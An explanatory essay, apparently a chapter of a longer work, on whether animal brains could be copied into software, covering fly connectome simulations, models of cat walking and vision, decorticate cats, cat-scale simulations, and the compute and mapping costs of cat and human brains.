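Infobae's *Google creó el mapa del cerebro de una mosca* (2026) describes how a simulated fly brain plays DOOM. The brightness and colour of each frame stimulate about 4,100 of its visual neurons, and the program translates the resulting activity into turning, moving and shooting. When the player takes damage, two dopamine neurons receive a pulse meant as punishment. After thousands of rounds, the simulated fly still could not survive. Wormuth said there was no evidence yet that it was learning, and an earlier version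 had failed tests of simple conditioning, according to PlayGround.ru's *Муху-дрозофилу научили играть в DOOM*.

Other programmers soon had the network playing Super Mario 64, where it repeatedly ran Mario into a wall, and Beat Saber, in which players hit blocks in time to music. In another project, Wormuth gave it $100 to trade bitcoin. After one day it had gained a dollar, which random trading could easily have produced.

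Mineault examined the demonstrations whose code was available and concluded that most do not show a full loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber player had trained on a single track, could not play others, and made little use of its visual input. Some projects put a flexible trained program on top of the connectome, and others trained the connectome's own connections. Mineault says the connectome is irrelevant in both cases, because the training could have produced the result without it.

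Failure at Doom is weak evidence against the model, since a real fly couldn't play Doom either. A test would be more informative if it used a task that flies perform, such as landing or following a mate, and compared the model with a rewired control that had the same input and output rules. Mineault wrote in September that running a full loop through an intact connectome was still a research problem. In October, Minnick and colleagues came closer to solving it, but their steering rule took the odour's location directly instead of getting it through the network.

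### From the fly to the cat

All these models rely on one fly's wiring being much like another's. The male map let researchers check this against an earlier map of a female brain. Qubit's *Hát persze, hogy már rá is csatlakoztatták egy muslica agyát a Doomra* (2026) reports that they matched 7,319 types of neuron between the two, and only 114 of those (1.6%) differed between the sexes. Another 262 types were found only in the male and 69 only in the female. The agreement is impressive given that the maps came from two flies of different sexes.

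According to Mineault, inherited wiring determines much of what a circuit does in a fly, whereas in the mammalian cortex much of it depends on learning. The difference is one of degree, since flies learn about odours and a kitten is born with much of its nervous system already organised. But it affects each method that worked in the fly.

Shiu and colleagues could combine one fly's wiring with neuron properties from other flies, then test the resulting model on still other flies. A cat's experience shapes the connections in its cortex, so measurements from several cats may not be compatible. Lappalainen and colleagues reduced their problem to 734 unknown numbers by assuming that cells of the same type work alike. Two cells of the same type in a cat's cortex may have learned to respond to different things, in which case their synapses would have to differ in strength. A modeller might have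 to estimate those strengths one by one, which the proposed compiler from images to neurons is meant to do.

Copying a newborn kitten would avoid some of this, because a newborn has had little time to learn. But the modeller would then need accurate rules for how its synapses change, and would have to give the copy experiences to learn from. A copy that had never seen anything would probably have as much trouble with surfaces as the kittens reared in the dark. Copying an adult cat means measuring the results of learning, which the fly models have not had to do. Minnick and colleagues' network began with connection strengths based only on the number of synapses, and it learned only through a rule and a reinforcement signal that they supplied.

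The fly programs were copied without being understood, but they can help people understand the circuits, because silencing a neuron in a program takes seconds and harms no animal. In *Connectome simulations identify a central pattern generator circuit for fly walking*, Pugliese, Chou and colleagues (2025) silenced neurons in a simulated nerve cord to look for those that produce the walking rhythm. According to Minnick and colleagues, Pugliese and Chou's team found a small circuit that does so. Researchers might learn about a cat's reflexes or walking in the same way, one circuit at a time.

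But somebody has to write the missing part where copying falls short. Minnick and colleagues had to write the rule that compares the odour on the fly's two sides and turns the fly. A cat program made this way might use a copied brain to register that a shelf is worth reaching, and a hand-written rule to measure the distance and time the jump. It could land on the shelf nearly every time without containing a copy of whatever a cat uses to judge the gap.

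## How much of the cat has been put into software

Nobody has a wiring map of a cat's brain, so nobody can simulate it the way modellers have simulated the fly's. They have built only a few models of separate parts of the cat, drawing on more than a century of experiments. The models of walking are the most advanced.

### Stepping without the brain

In 1911 Thomas Graham Brown worked in the Liverpool laboratory of Charles Sherrington, the leading physiologist of reflexes. Sherrington thought walking was a chain of reflexes, in which each movement stimulates sensors in the leg and their signals trigger the next movement. *Blue plaque review series* (Calabrese and Marder, 2026) describes how Brown tested this idea on a cat. He cut the nerve roots that carry sensation from the hind legs to the spinal cord, and disabled every hind leg muscle except one that flexes an ankle and one that extends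 it. He tied the tendons of those two muscles to levers that recorded their contractions on a turning drum. Then he cut the spinal cord just above the part that controls the hind legs.

The ankle flexed, and then the two muscles contracted in turn for a while, much as they do when a cat walks. Neither the brain nor any signal from the leg could have timed this, so the rhythm must have come from the spinal cord. Brown later saw stepping in cat fetuses, which suggested that cats don't have to learn it. He thought that the rhythm alone might take a cat across a flat floor, but that stalking prey over rough ground would also need reflexes. Other physiologists largely ignored the result for about 50 years.

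Brown proposed that the spinal cord contains two groups of neurons, which he called half-centres. One drives the flexors and the other the extensors, and each inhibits the other, so only one is active at a time. They switch when the active group fatigues or when the silent one rebounds from inhibition.

A small model shows how tiring can produce a rhythm. Let *y*_F and *y*_E be the outputs of the flexor and extensor half-centres, and let *a*_F and *a*_E be how tired each one is:

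*y*_F = max(0, *D* − *w* · *y*_E − *b* · *a*_F)

*y*_E = max(0, *D* − *w* · *y*_F − *b* · *a*_E)

τ · d*a*_F/d*t* = *y*_F − *a*_F,  τ · d*a*_E/d*t* = *y*_E − *a*_E

Both half-centres receive the same steady drive *D*. The number *w* sets how strongly they inhibit each other, *b* sets how much fatigue reduces their output, and τ sets how quickly fatigue builds up and fades.

If *D* = 1, *w* = 2 and *b* = 2, and the flexor half-centre has just taken over with a fatigue of 0.136, its output is 1 − 2 × 0.136, or 0.728. It inhibits the extensor half-centre by twice that, 1.456, which exceeds the drive of 1 and keeps the extensor half-centre silent. As the flexor half-centre's fatigue builds up, its output falls, while the extensor half-centre recovers. After 0.85τ, the flexor half-centre's fatigue has reached 0.318 and its output has fallen to 0.364. The inhibition (0.728) and the effect of the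 extensor half-centre's remaining fatigue (2 × 0.136) now add up to 1, equal to the drive, so the extensor half-centre starts to fire. This inhibits the flexor half-centre, which then inhibits the extensor half-centre less, and the two quickly switch. If τ is half a second, they switch about every 0.43 seconds.

This works only if fatigue is strong enough. With *b* = 0.5, the flexor half-centre's output settles at 0.667 and its inhibition of the extensor half-centre, which never fires, at 1.33, so the leg stays lifted. Brown understood that mutual inhibition doesn't guarantee a rhythm.

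He may still have been wrong about the mechanism. According to *Fast Silencing Reveals a Lost Role for Reciprocal Inhibition in Locomotion*, rhythmic bursts continued on one side of the spinal cord after experimenters surgically separated it from the other in lampreys, turtles, mice and other animals. Bursts also continued when drugs blocked mutual inhibition, though the paper argues that it does have a role. *Biological data questions the support of the self inhibition* raises doubts about fatigue, the other half of the explanation. Calabrese and Marder report that no one has yet found the circuit for walking in any vertebrate. Modellers therefore know much more about what the cat's spinal cord does than about how it is wired.

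### A model of two hind legs

After a cat's spinal cord is cut, its hind legs can still keep pace with a treadmill, even though they can get little information from the brain about the treadmill's speed. In *Operation regimes of spinal circuits controlling locomotion*, Rybak, Shevtsova and colleagues (2024) built a model to explain how. They used recordings from seven intact cats and six "spinal" cats, whose cords had been surgically cut. The spinal cats walked with their hind legs while their front legs rested on a platform.

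In both groups, a faster belt shortened the time each foot spent on the ground but hardly changed the time it spent in the air. When one belt ran faster than the other, the two hind legs still took the same time per step, and the leg on the fast belt spent longer in the air. Spinal cats walked steadily even at 0.1 metres per second, but intact cats on a belt moving at 0.3 metres per second or less took a few steps, stopped and sometimes sat down.

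The model contains ten groups of neurons for each hind leg, including a flexor and an extensor half-centre, and 27 numbers set the strengths of the connections and inputs. Much of the wiring comes from genetic experiments on mice, because most of those methods don't work in cats. In each half-centre, an average voltage *V* changes according to:

*C* · d*V*/d*t* = −*I*_NaP − *I*_leak − *I*_exc − *I*_inh

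The last two terms are the currents from excitatory and inhibitory synapses. *I*_NaP is a sodium current that excites the half-centre and then slowly shuts off, which has the same effect as fatigue. With enough drive, it also lets a half-centre burst without a partner, which Brown had argued against.

Sensory feedback comes in two forms. A signal that the extensor muscles are carrying weight keeps the leg on the ground. The other signal, *E*₁, comes from the hip flexors as the belt drags the foot backwards and stretches them, and it tells the flexor half-centre to lift the leg. It grows with the time since the foot landed and with the belt's speed β raised to the power 1.25. If the belt speed doubles, *E*₁ reaches any given level about 2.4 times sooner, so the leg lifts earlier. The brain's drive α weakens this feedback, whose effect on the flexor half-centre is:

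1.4 · *E*₁ / (1 + 4α)

The feedback has its full effect in a spinal cat, where α is 0, and a fifth of that effect in an intact cat at top speed, where α is 1.

The model behaves in three ways, depending on the drive. With little or no drive, the leg stays on the ground until a signal from the leg or brain makes it lift. With more drive, the flexor half-centre bursts by itself and the extensor half-centre fires in the gaps. With still more drive, neither half-centre could produce a rhythm alone, but together they alternate much as Brown proposed. Sherrington's explanation by reflexes and Brown's by rhythm can therefore both be correct, at different speeds.

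The model reproduces how the timing of steps changes with speed in both groups of cats, whether the two belts run at the same speed or at different speeds. However, its account of the spinal cats isn't entirely consistent. Rybak and colleagues conclude that a cut cord can only switch between phases of the step in response to signals from the legs, but they attribute the longer swing on a fast belt to feedback pushing that leg's circuit into true half-centre alternation.

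They also suggest why intact cats won't walk slowly on a treadmill, though the same cats will walk slowly across a floor if they choose to. When they removed both kinds of feedback from the intact model, it had no rhythm below 0.35 metres per second, so at such speeds a cat may need its brain or its legs to trigger every step. But with its feedback in place, the intact model keeps stepping at those speeds. It can't sit down, and it doesn't include whatever makes a cat lose interest.

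In *Operation of spinal sensorimotor circuits controlling phase durations*, Rybak, Shevtsova and colleagues (2025) tested the model on a new case, cats with only one side of the spinal cord cut. They assumed that the brain's drive would mostly control the uninjured side and that feedback would mostly control the injured side. The simulated changes in step timing were similar to those in real cats in direction, though not in exact size. This is better evidence for the model than its fit to the original recordings.

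### Adding muscles and a hole in the floor

Neither of those models has legs, so "walking" means that the right groups of neurons take turns for the right lengths of time, and the model can't stumble. Shinohara, Ambe and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms of adaptive interlimb coordination to sudden ground loss*, connected similar circuits to a simulated trunk and two hind legs, with seven muscles in each leg. A learning procedure set 13 numbers that determined how the circuits drove the muscles and how strong the feedback was. It favoured settings that kept the model walking for a long time with little muscle activity, on a treadmill whose surface moved up or down by 2 cm between steps. The procedure used no recordings from cats, but the resulting joint movements resembled a real cat's.

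The researchers then made a hole appear under the left foot, which had never happened during training. The foot went in, the leg overextended, and the stretched flexor muscles made the leg lift early. The right leg stayed down and carried the weight. Real spinal cats respond the same way.

A version trained only on a level surface fell over at the hole. So did a version without the muscle-length signal and one without the muscle-force signal, even after fresh training on the uneven surface, although both still walked well on the flat. Walking on the flat, like the lobster's stomach rhythm, is weak evidence of which circuit produced it. The hole was a much better test because it showed differences between models that had looked the same on the flat.

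The simulated cat is two-dimensional, so it can't fall sideways, and its front legs don't move. Its hips drop further into the hole than a real cat's do. But of the cat models described here, it is the closest to a control program, because it receives sensory signals from a body and sends muscle commands that keep the body upright. It was partly copied and partly trained, and it controls one activity of a cat's hindquarters.

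### What machine vision took from the cat

The research on cat vision has had far more influence outside biology. In the late 1950s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single neurons in the visual cortex of anaesthetised cats while projecting shapes onto a screen. Spots of light produced little response. One neuron finally responded strongly when the edge of a glass slide moved across the projector. Hubel and Wiesel found that many of these neurons respond to lines or edges at a particular angle.

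In a 1962 paper, Hubel and Wiesel distinguished two types of cell. A simple cell responds to a line at its preferred angle in one exact place. A complex cell also responds to a line at its preferred angle, but anywhere within a larger area. They proposed that a simple cell adds up signals from cells whose small patches of the view lie in a row, and that a complex cell receives signals from many simple cells with the same preferred angle.

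A small example shows why that would work. Suppose a simple cell takes input from a 3 × 3 grid of points, each dark (0) or bright (1). It multiplies the three points in each row by −1, 2 and −1, adds up the results, and fires if the total is above zero. A bright vertical line down the middle column gives 3 × 2 = 6. If the line moves one column to the right, the total is −3 and the cell does not fire. A horizontal line gives −1 + 2 − 1 = 0, and so does a uniformly bright grid. A complex cell then takes the largest output from several such cells covering neighbouring places. It gives 6 wherever the vertical line falls among them, and still does not fire for a horizontal line.

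Kunihiko Fukushima, who worked for the Japanese broadcaster NHK, turned this proposal into a program that he published in 1980 as the neocognitron. It had layers of S-cells that detected features, as simple cells do, and layers of C-cells that tolerated shifts in position, as complex cells do. Fukushima stacked several pairs of these layers so that later ones could combine edges into corners and corners into whole characters. The network learned its features from unlabelled pictures.

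In 1989 LeCun and his colleagues at Bell Labs kept the local detectors but trained the whole network on labelled examples, adjusting every connection to reduce the errors in its answers. Their network read handwritten digits from American postcodes and got about 5% of new ones wrong. Each feature detector used the same numbers at every position in the image, so the network had 64,660 connections but only 9,760 separate numbers to learn. Networks of this type are called convolutional. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained one with about 60 million learned numbers on 1.2 million photographs. Its error rate in an image-recognition contest was 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the next-best entry, and most researchers in machine vision soon switched to such networks.

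Engineers took from the cat the idea of detecting small features locally, allowing for shifts in position, and combining the results. This was a sketch of an architecture and included none of the cat's synapse strengths. Engineers supplied the training method, the labelled pictures and the fast processors. They also made the software use exactly the same connection strengths at different positions, which a brain has no known way of doing, since a neuron can't copy its synapses to another part of the cortex.

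The cat's contribution may not have been necessary. When engineers train a convolutional network on photographs, its first layer develops detectors for edges at various angles without being programmed to. Since 2020, vision networks called transformers have matched convolutional ones when given enough training data, with much less of this structure built in. Hubel and Wiesel's finding probably still saved engineers years of searching. It is also the best example of research on an animal's brain producing something general, and it required neither a connectome nor complete software for controlling a cat.

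A network that labels photographs does only part of what a cat does with its eyes. In *Documentation of the Development of Various Visuomotor Responses in Typically Reared Kittens*, kittens that had spent their first six weeks in darkness could follow a moving target, and even strike at it, within a day of first seeing light, but their ability to see fine detail took about three months to develop. The experimenters infer that different groups of neurons support the two abilities. A program could therefore be very good at recognising a mouse in a picture without being able to guide a paw towards one.

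### Cats without a cortex

Hubel and Wiesel worked on the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, but a 1976 experiment gives a reason to doubt that most of a cat's program is there. Surgeons removed the entire cortex from newborn kittens. As adults, the cats ate, drank and groomed themselves. Merker (2007) reports that such cats also move purposefully, find their way by sight and touch, mate and care for their young. Two of them learned to choose between visual patterns in a T-shaped maze.

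Biologists have studied rats without a cortex in more detail. The rats climb, swim, play, fight and raise pups, and according to Merker a casual visitor to the laboratory wouldn't notice anything wrong with them. An expert would notice differences in how they move and hold themselves, and the rats lose some skilled movements. *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness* adds that they often do ordinary things at the wrong time or in the wrong place.

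Merker concludes that the machinery for starting, organising and steering these behaviours lies below the cortex, mainly in the upper brainstem. Evidence from electrical stimulation supports this conclusion. In intact animals, stimulating the midbrain or the region just above it tends to produce a whole, natural-looking behaviour, such as exploration or defence, while stimulating higher or lower parts more often produces fragments. On this account, the cortex is one of several systems whose signals compete to determine where the animal looks and what it does, and the brainstem selects among them.

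The kittens are limited evidence for this. They lost their cortex at birth, so the rest of the brain may have developed to do work it doesn't do in a normal cat. Choosing a pattern in a maze is also much easier than catching a bird. And the jumping mice described earlier failed more often when researchers suppressed part of their visual cortex, so an intact animal uses its cortex to judge a gap.

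Even so, the program seems to be built in layers that can work without the layers above them, as in Brooks's robots. In *Hierarchical motor control in mammals and machines* (2019), Merel, Botvinick and Wayne call this partial autonomy and list it among the design principles that recur in programs for controlling simulated bodies. A lower layer that can walk by itself needs only occasional instructions from above, such as which way to turn.

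A modeller could start with the spinal cat and then move on to the cat without a cortex. Both animals lack part of the program, so a partial program could be tested against each of them. Models of the spinal cat already exist. Modelling the cat without a cortex would be a much bigger step, because that animal has needs and acts on them.

### The simulation with as many neurons as a cat's cortex

In November 2009, a team from IBM and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory announced a simulation bigger than a cat's cortex. *The Cat is Out of the Bag* (Ananthanarayanan, Esser and colleagues, 2009) reports that it had 1.617 billion neurons and 8.87 trillion synapses, or about 5,500 synapses per neuron. The simulation ran on a supercomputer with 147,456 processors and filled all 144 terabytes of its memory, about 16 bytes per synapse.

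Press accounts disagree about the simulation's speed. The Register's *IBM lab builds computerized cat brain* (2009) gives a slowdown of 100 to 1,000 times in one paragraph and 83 times in the next. In the paper, the larger simulation runs about 643 times slower than real time for each hertz of the neurons' average firing rate. If the neurons fire once a second on average, one second of activity takes nearly 11 minutes to compute, and if they fire twice as often, it takes twice as long. At the lower rate, the two seconds a cat spends preparing to jump would take about 21 minutes to compute.

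Five days after the announcement, Henry Markram, who led a rival project in Switzerland called Blue Brain, wrote to IBM's chief technology officer to call it a hoax. eWeek's *Rival Scientist Calls IBM Cat Brain Simulation a Scam* quotes him as writing that the simulation was "not even close to an ant's brain in complexity". His main complaint was about the neurons, which were single points with no branches or detailed ion channels. In his view, this left out 99.999% of the brain.

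Dharmendra Modha, who led the IBM team, had claimed less than the headlines suggested. In *The Cat is Out of the Bag and BlueMatter*, Modha (2009) says that the simulation exceeds the scale of a cat's cortex, meaning its numbers of neurons and synapses. According to The Kurzweil Library's *IBM Cat Brain Simulation Dismissed as ‘Hoax’ by Rival Scientist* (2009), he had also said before the announcement that the simulation was "really not as powerful as a cat's brain in terms of function".

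Markram was right that matching a brain's size doesn't reproduce its function, but more detailed neurons would not have solved that problem. Shiu and colleagues' fly model makes good predictions with equally crude neurons, because it has a real fly's wiring. The IBM team had only measurements of how neurons in the cat's visual cortex typically connect, so their network had realistic connection statistics but not the wiring of any actual cat. It also had no eyes, muscles or brainstem, so it produced no behaviour that could be checked against a real cat's.

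Blue Brain, which used more elaborate neurons, had much the same problem. Scientific American notes that both groups' models ran far slower than real time. It also quotes Markram as saying in 2009, about building a human brain, that "we can do it in 10 years", but nobody did. The IBM simulation did show that a computer of 2009 could store a network of this size and run it slowly. So a lack of storage is probably not why there is no cat program, at least if point neurons are detailed enough.

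### Hunting, territory and changes of mind

No model of a cat covers hunting. A hunting program would need to notice prey, creep up, wait, judge when to pounce and cope with an animal that runs in an unexpected direction. Its behaviour would also have to change with the cat's state and history. *Killing behaviors in rodents* suggests how much, through experiments on rats that kill mice. Hungry rats that had first competed with other rats for food killed four times as many mice as rats that were only hungry. The rats at first chased, carried, pawed and bit the mice, but with practice they cut the attack down to a quick paw and bite. Nobody has comparable data from cats in a form that a modeller could use.

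Existing software also lacks a cat's ability to learn a territory. A cat has to remember where the warm walls and open windows on its street are, and update that memory when a new dog moves in. *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness* reports that rats without a hippocampus, a part of the brain needed for forming memories, keep nearly all their innate behaviour but can't learn new tasks. Similarly, a program could walk, see and groom like a cat but still not know its way around a new house after a month.

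A cat also has to choose what to do. Bradshaw (2012) points out that cats' responses to the outside world depend on their internal state, and that illness can change those responses too. Merel and colleagues contrast animals, which have to feed, fight, flee and mate, with typical trained programs, which have a single narrow objective. Shinohara and colleagues' simulated cat has a narrow objective of this kind, since it was trained only to keep walking without wasting effort.

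A program with several objectives can waste time switching between them. Suppose a cat is equally hungry and thirsty, and its food and water are at opposite ends of a house. If its program always acts on the greatest need, the cat eats one mouthful, becomes slightly more thirsty than hungry, and sets off for the water. After one sip it goes back to the food. The program needs a way to keep the cat at one activity but still let it stop at once if a dog comes in. The best choice of activity also depends on where the cat is.

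Brown's half-centres suggest an answer, because drives that inhibit one another would keep an animal at its current activity until the need behind it had weakened considerably. Merker proposes that something like this happens in the zona incerta, a small region deep in the brain with connections to about 50 others. Rats with damage there show no obvious problems, which Merker expects, since the loss might only make their choices slightly worse. Testing the idea would require measuring how well an animal divides its time between its needs, with and without the region.

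## How much larger a human brain is than a cat's

A human brain has about 71 times as many neurons as a cat's but weighs only about 39 times as much, because its neurons are packed more densely. So if a human differs from a cat only in amount, as step 4 of the argument claims, the size of the difference depends on what one measures.

The best neuron count for a cat comes from *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain* (2017). Jardim-Messeder, Lambert and colleagues used Herculano-Houzel's method to count the neurons in half of one pet cat's brain, then doubled the result to get 1.2 billion. About 943 million of these were in the cerebellum, which helps to coordinate movement. Another 250 million were in the cortex, and only 22 million were elsewhere. A different cat's count might differ noticeably, since one of the two dogs they studied had 45% more cortical neurons than the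 other. But an error of that size would hardly matter beside the 71-fold gap between cats and humans.

The other neuron counts below, the synapse counts, and the estimates for simulating a mouse come from Zanichelli and colleagues. The simulation figures for cats and humans are derived from the mouse estimates. A petaFLOP/s is 10^15 arithmetic operations per second, and a GPU is a processor that does many calculations at once.

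| Animal | Neurons | Synapses | Computing power | Memory | Cost of a wiring map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 302 | About 5,000 | One GPU | One GPU | About $5 million (done) |
| Fly (brain only) | 140,000 | Over 50 million | One GPU | One GPU | 33 person-years of checking, plus imaging (done) |
| Mouse | 70 million | Not counted | 0.1 petaFLOP/s | 1–2 terabytes | $70 million to $7 billion |
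| Cat | 1.2 billion | Not counted | 1.7 petaFLOP/s | 17–35 terabytes | $1.2 billion to $120 billion |
| Human | 86 billion | 100–1,000 trillion | 120 petaFLOP/s | 1,200–2,500 terabytes | $86 billion to $8.6 trillion |

The synapse counts are the weakest part of this comparison. A cubic millimetre of mouse cortex contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, or roughly 4,400 synapses per neuron. The best estimate for the human neocortex, which makes up most of the cortex, is 164 trillion synapses, or about 10,000 per neuron. But a study comparing macaques with mice found two to five times fewer synapses on the macaques' neurons. The ratio of human to cat synapses could be well above or below 71.

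Neuron counts are also misleading because the cerebellum has about 80% of the neurons in both cats and humans, and most of these have few synapses. One model of the human cerebellum, based on anatomical measurements, has 68 billion neurons and only 5.4 trillion synapses, or about 80 per neuron.

### Running a cat or a human

Zanichelli and colleagues allow each mouse neuron and its synapses 0.3 to 4 million operations per second and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory, depending on how detailed the model is. The integrate-and-fire formula needs at most 40,000 operations per second per neuron, so synapses account for most of the computation even in the simpler models. For all 70 million neurons, the total is roughly 0.1 petaFLOP/s and 1 to 2 terabytes.

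If cat and human neurons cost the same to simulate as mouse neurons, the rest is multiplication:

Cat: 1,215 million / 70 million ≈ 17.4, so 0.1 × 17.4 ≈ 1.7 petaFLOP/s

H: 86,000 million / 70 million ≈ 1,229, so 0.1 × 1,229 ≈ 120 petaFLOP/s

The memory needed grows by the same factors. A Blackwell Ultra, one of the largest GPUs of 2025, has 288 gigabytes, so about 60 to 120 of them could hold a model of the cat's brain and about 4,300 to 8,500 could hold a model of the human's. El Capitan, an American supercomputer that was running by 2025, has 5,400 terabytes of fast memory and can do 1,740 petaFLOP/s. On paper, anyone with a machine like that in 2026 has enough hardware for a model of a human brain with simple neurons, and a model of a cat's would need only a small part of it.

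In practice, the processors spend much of their time waiting for data. Since 2004, the fastest supercomputers have become about 42,000 times faster, but their memory has become only about 540 times larger, and the links between chips have improved more slowly than the chips. Researchers at Fudan University in China have simulated 86 billion neurons on about 14,000 GPUs, but the simulation ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time, depending on how often the neurons fired.

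It was also a poor copy of a brain. According to Schons, the researchers estimated the wiring from an MRI scan of one of their own brains, and the scan was far too coarse to show individual cells. They gave each neuron an average of about 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth as many as a real neuron has. Like IBM's cat-scale simulation of 2009, it had roughly the right number of neurons but not the wiring of any actual animal.

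The estimates for the mouse leave out the lasting changes in synapses that let an animal learn. Without those changes, a simulated cat could jump to a shelf but never get better at it, so the software would not meet the definition of a control program. Nobody knows how much computation learning would add. But updating a synapse only when a spike arrives, instead of every tenth of a millisecond, could cut the computation by a factor of a hundred or more, which is larger than the gap between a cat and a human.

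The level of detail matters even more. In their roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that simulating a human brain would take between 10^15 and 10^30 operations per second, depending on how much biology the model has to include. A factor of 71 is small compared with that range of 15 powers of ten. Existing computers are powerful enough to simulate either brain if simple neurons are enough, but not if the model has to include every molecule.

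### The price of a wiring map

The original map of the worm's nervous system cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, and recent maps of larval zebrafish brains cost roughly $100 per neuron. At $100 a neuron, mapping a mouse brain would cost $7 billion, a cat brain about $120 billion and a human brain $8.6 trillion. At $1 a neuron, the costs would fall to $70 million, $1.2 billion and $86 billion, so mapping a human brain would cost less than mapping a cat brain at $100 a neuron.

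Estimates for the mouse have already fallen a long way. A 2023 report for the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200 million to $300 million, and that proofreading, in which people check and correct the neurons that software has traced, would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion. It estimated that the whole project could take 17 years. Schons now thinks it would take about five years and $100 million, or about $1.40 per neuron.

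Most of the saving comes from proofreading. Zanichelli and colleagues report that correcting the local branches of a single neuron in the mouse cortex took about 40 hours, which costs $400 at $10 an hour. PATHFINDER, an AI system from Google, reportedly lets people proofread 84 times as much tissue in the same time, which would bring the cost below $5. Schons also counts on expansion microscopy, which allows the use of faster light microscopes, and on protein "barcodes" that give each neuron its own combination of colours, so that software can match pieces of the same cell.

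The $100 million is still a projection. Zanichelli and colleagues, whose report Schons co-wrote, also say that proofreading a mouse brain could cost more than $1 billion at the prices of the time. The barcode method's main demonstration covered about a hundredth of a cubic millimetre, and a mouse brain is some 45,000 times larger. But working tools have lowered the cost, and a mouse map seems likely to cost well under the 2023 estimate.

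Estimating the cost of a brain map from the number of neurons probably gives too low a figure for the cat. Microscopes image volumes of tissue, and a cat's brain has about 78 times the volume of a mouse's but only 17 times as many neurons. If Schons is right about the mouse and costs rise in proportion to volume, mapping a cat's brain would cost nearly $8 billion instead of $1.7 billion, and mapping a human's would cost about $270 billion instead of $120 billion.

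Mapping a human brain would also be a huge industrial project. Finishing within ten years at current speeds would take about 30,000 electron microscopes. At a resolution of 10 nanometres, the images would fill at least 2 billion terabytes, although software can compress such images about 128-fold and still leave the neurons traceable. A funder could shorten the project by buying more microscopes, and the preserved brain can be stored in the meantime.

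### Recording from a living brain

More money would not make a living brain transparent. Researchers can make a mouse's neurons glow when active, as they do with the worm's, but brain tissue scatters light, so even the best methods can pick out single cells only to a depth of about 1.3 mm. A rough calculation shows how quickly this becomes a problem. If a brain were a sphere of radius *r*, and researchers could see to a depth *d* from every side, the visible fraction would be:

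1 − (1 − *d*/*r*)³

With *d* at 1.3 mm, this gives 62% for a brain with the volume of a mouse's, 18% for a cat's and 6% for a human's. Real experiments cover much less, because nobody can remove the whole skull and look from below. The largest recordings in mice cover about a million neurons, or roughly 1% of the brain, at only two readings per second.

Electrodes can reach deeper and detect every spike, but each one picks up only the neurons close to it. Inserting enough of them to reach every neuron would ruin the tissue. Zanichelli and colleagues discuss tiny implants that would use ultrasound for power and communication, and think ultrasound methods might one day cover a brain as large as a mouse's. They expect that it will never be feasible to record every neuron individually in a human brain.

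They may be too pessimistic about methods that nobody has invented yet. But with the methods now in sight, anyone who wants to copy a cat, or even a mouse, will have to infer most neurons' behaviour from dead tissue, as the proposed compiler would. Complete recordings of a fly's brain look difficult but feasible, so the recording problem becomes severe somewhere between the fly and the mouse.

Ethics also limits what researchers can measure in humans. They can't use the glowing proteins, which require genetic engineering. Surgeons have instead recorded up to about 100 neurons at a time with a fine probe, usually for 10 to 20 minutes during an operation. Even if researchers learned to infer a cat neuron's behaviour from its structure, they would have few ways to check whether the same rules held in a person.

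### Cows, bears and elephants

A larger brain doesn't necessarily do more. A cow's brain weighs more than ten times as much as a cat's, but cows are not obviously better than cats at anything difficult. Having more neurons doesn't necessarily mean doing more either. The blesbok and the greater kudu, two antelopes, have between 3.0 and 4.9 billion neurons, at least two and a half times as many as a cat. An African elephant has about 257 billion, three times as many as a human.

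Jardim-Messeder and colleagues think the number of neurons in the cortex is a better guide. An elephant has about 257 billion neurons, with nearly 45 in its cerebellum for each one in its cortex. If few are anywhere else, its cortex has about 5.6 billion (257 billion / 45.8). A human cortex has about 16 billion, more than an elephant's and about 64 times as many as a cat's.

A heavier cortex does not always have more neurons. A brown bear's cortex is about nine times as heavy as a cat's, and its whole brain has nearly eight times as many neurons, but both animals have about 250 million neurons in the cortex. A raccoon has 438 million in a cortex that weighs the same as a cat's. The dogs averaged 528 million, only slightly fewer than a lion's 545 million. From these counts, Jardim-Messeder and colleagues predict that dogs are more flexible thinkers than cats and that raccoons are about as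 capable as dogs.

Jardim-Messeder and colleagues have only indirect evidence that neuron numbers are linked to ability. Primates with larger brains have more neurons and tend to do better on mental tasks. Crows and their relatives do about as well as some primates with much bigger brains, and have similar numbers of neurons in the part of the brain that corresponds to the cortex. But the researchers acknowledge that nobody has systematically compared cats, dogs and raccoons on the same tasks. Comparing cats with bears would be especially useful, because their abilities should differ greatly if total neurons matter, but hardly at all if cortical neurons do.

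Even if the number of cortical neurons tracks flexible thinking, it is a poor measure of the whole control program. The kittens that lost their cortex kept about 80% of their neurons and still behaved much like cats. Merker places most of the machinery that steers such behaviour in the upper brainstem, which belongs to a part of the brain with only 22 million neurons, less than a third of the number in a mouse's whole brain. Some of the most important parts of a cat's software may therefore run on very few of its neurons.

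### From the fly to the cat, and from the cat to the human

A cat's brain has about 8,700 times as many neurons as a fly's, and a human's has about 71 times as many as a cat's. That is about 13 doublings from fly to cat and about six more from cat to human. The two steps differ even more by volume, since a cat's brain is about 870,000 times the size of a fly's and a human's is under 40 times the size of a cat's. If mapping and computing keep getting cheaper by a steady percentage each year, the wait between being able to afford them for a fly's brain and for a cat's should be at least twice as long as the wait between the cat's and the human's.

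A cat has only 1.4% as many neurons as a human, so at a fixed price per neuron, mapping its brain would cost only 1.4% as much. But copying a cat is the harder step for whoever has to invent the methods, partly because they must work without complete recordings. Copying a human after that would mostly be a matter of expense, provided that the rules for inferring a neuron's behaviour still worked. For someone writing the software rather than copying a brain, the ratios are much less informative, because 71 times as many neurons might require several new ideas or none.

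In May 2026, the Allen Institute reported an estimate that researchers could fully emulate a fly or a larval zebrafish within three to eight years. It expected a human emulation to need something like an entire data centre.

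## How long the program would be and who could write it

A human brain has 71 times as many neurons as a cat's, but the human genome is only about 28% longer. The length of an animal's genome limits how long the inborn part of its control program has to be. Program length here means description length, the length of the shortest program that does a given job. That program can be much shorter than its output. For example, a few lines of code can print a million digits of pi.

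### What a genome can hold

DNA is a string of four chemical letters, so it takes two bits to record each one. With the length that *A chromosome-scale fishing cat reference genome* gives for the domestic cat, the totals are:

H: 3.1 billion × 2 = 6.2 billion bits, or about 775 megabytes

Cat: 2.426 billion × 2 = 4.85 billion bits, or about 606 megabytes

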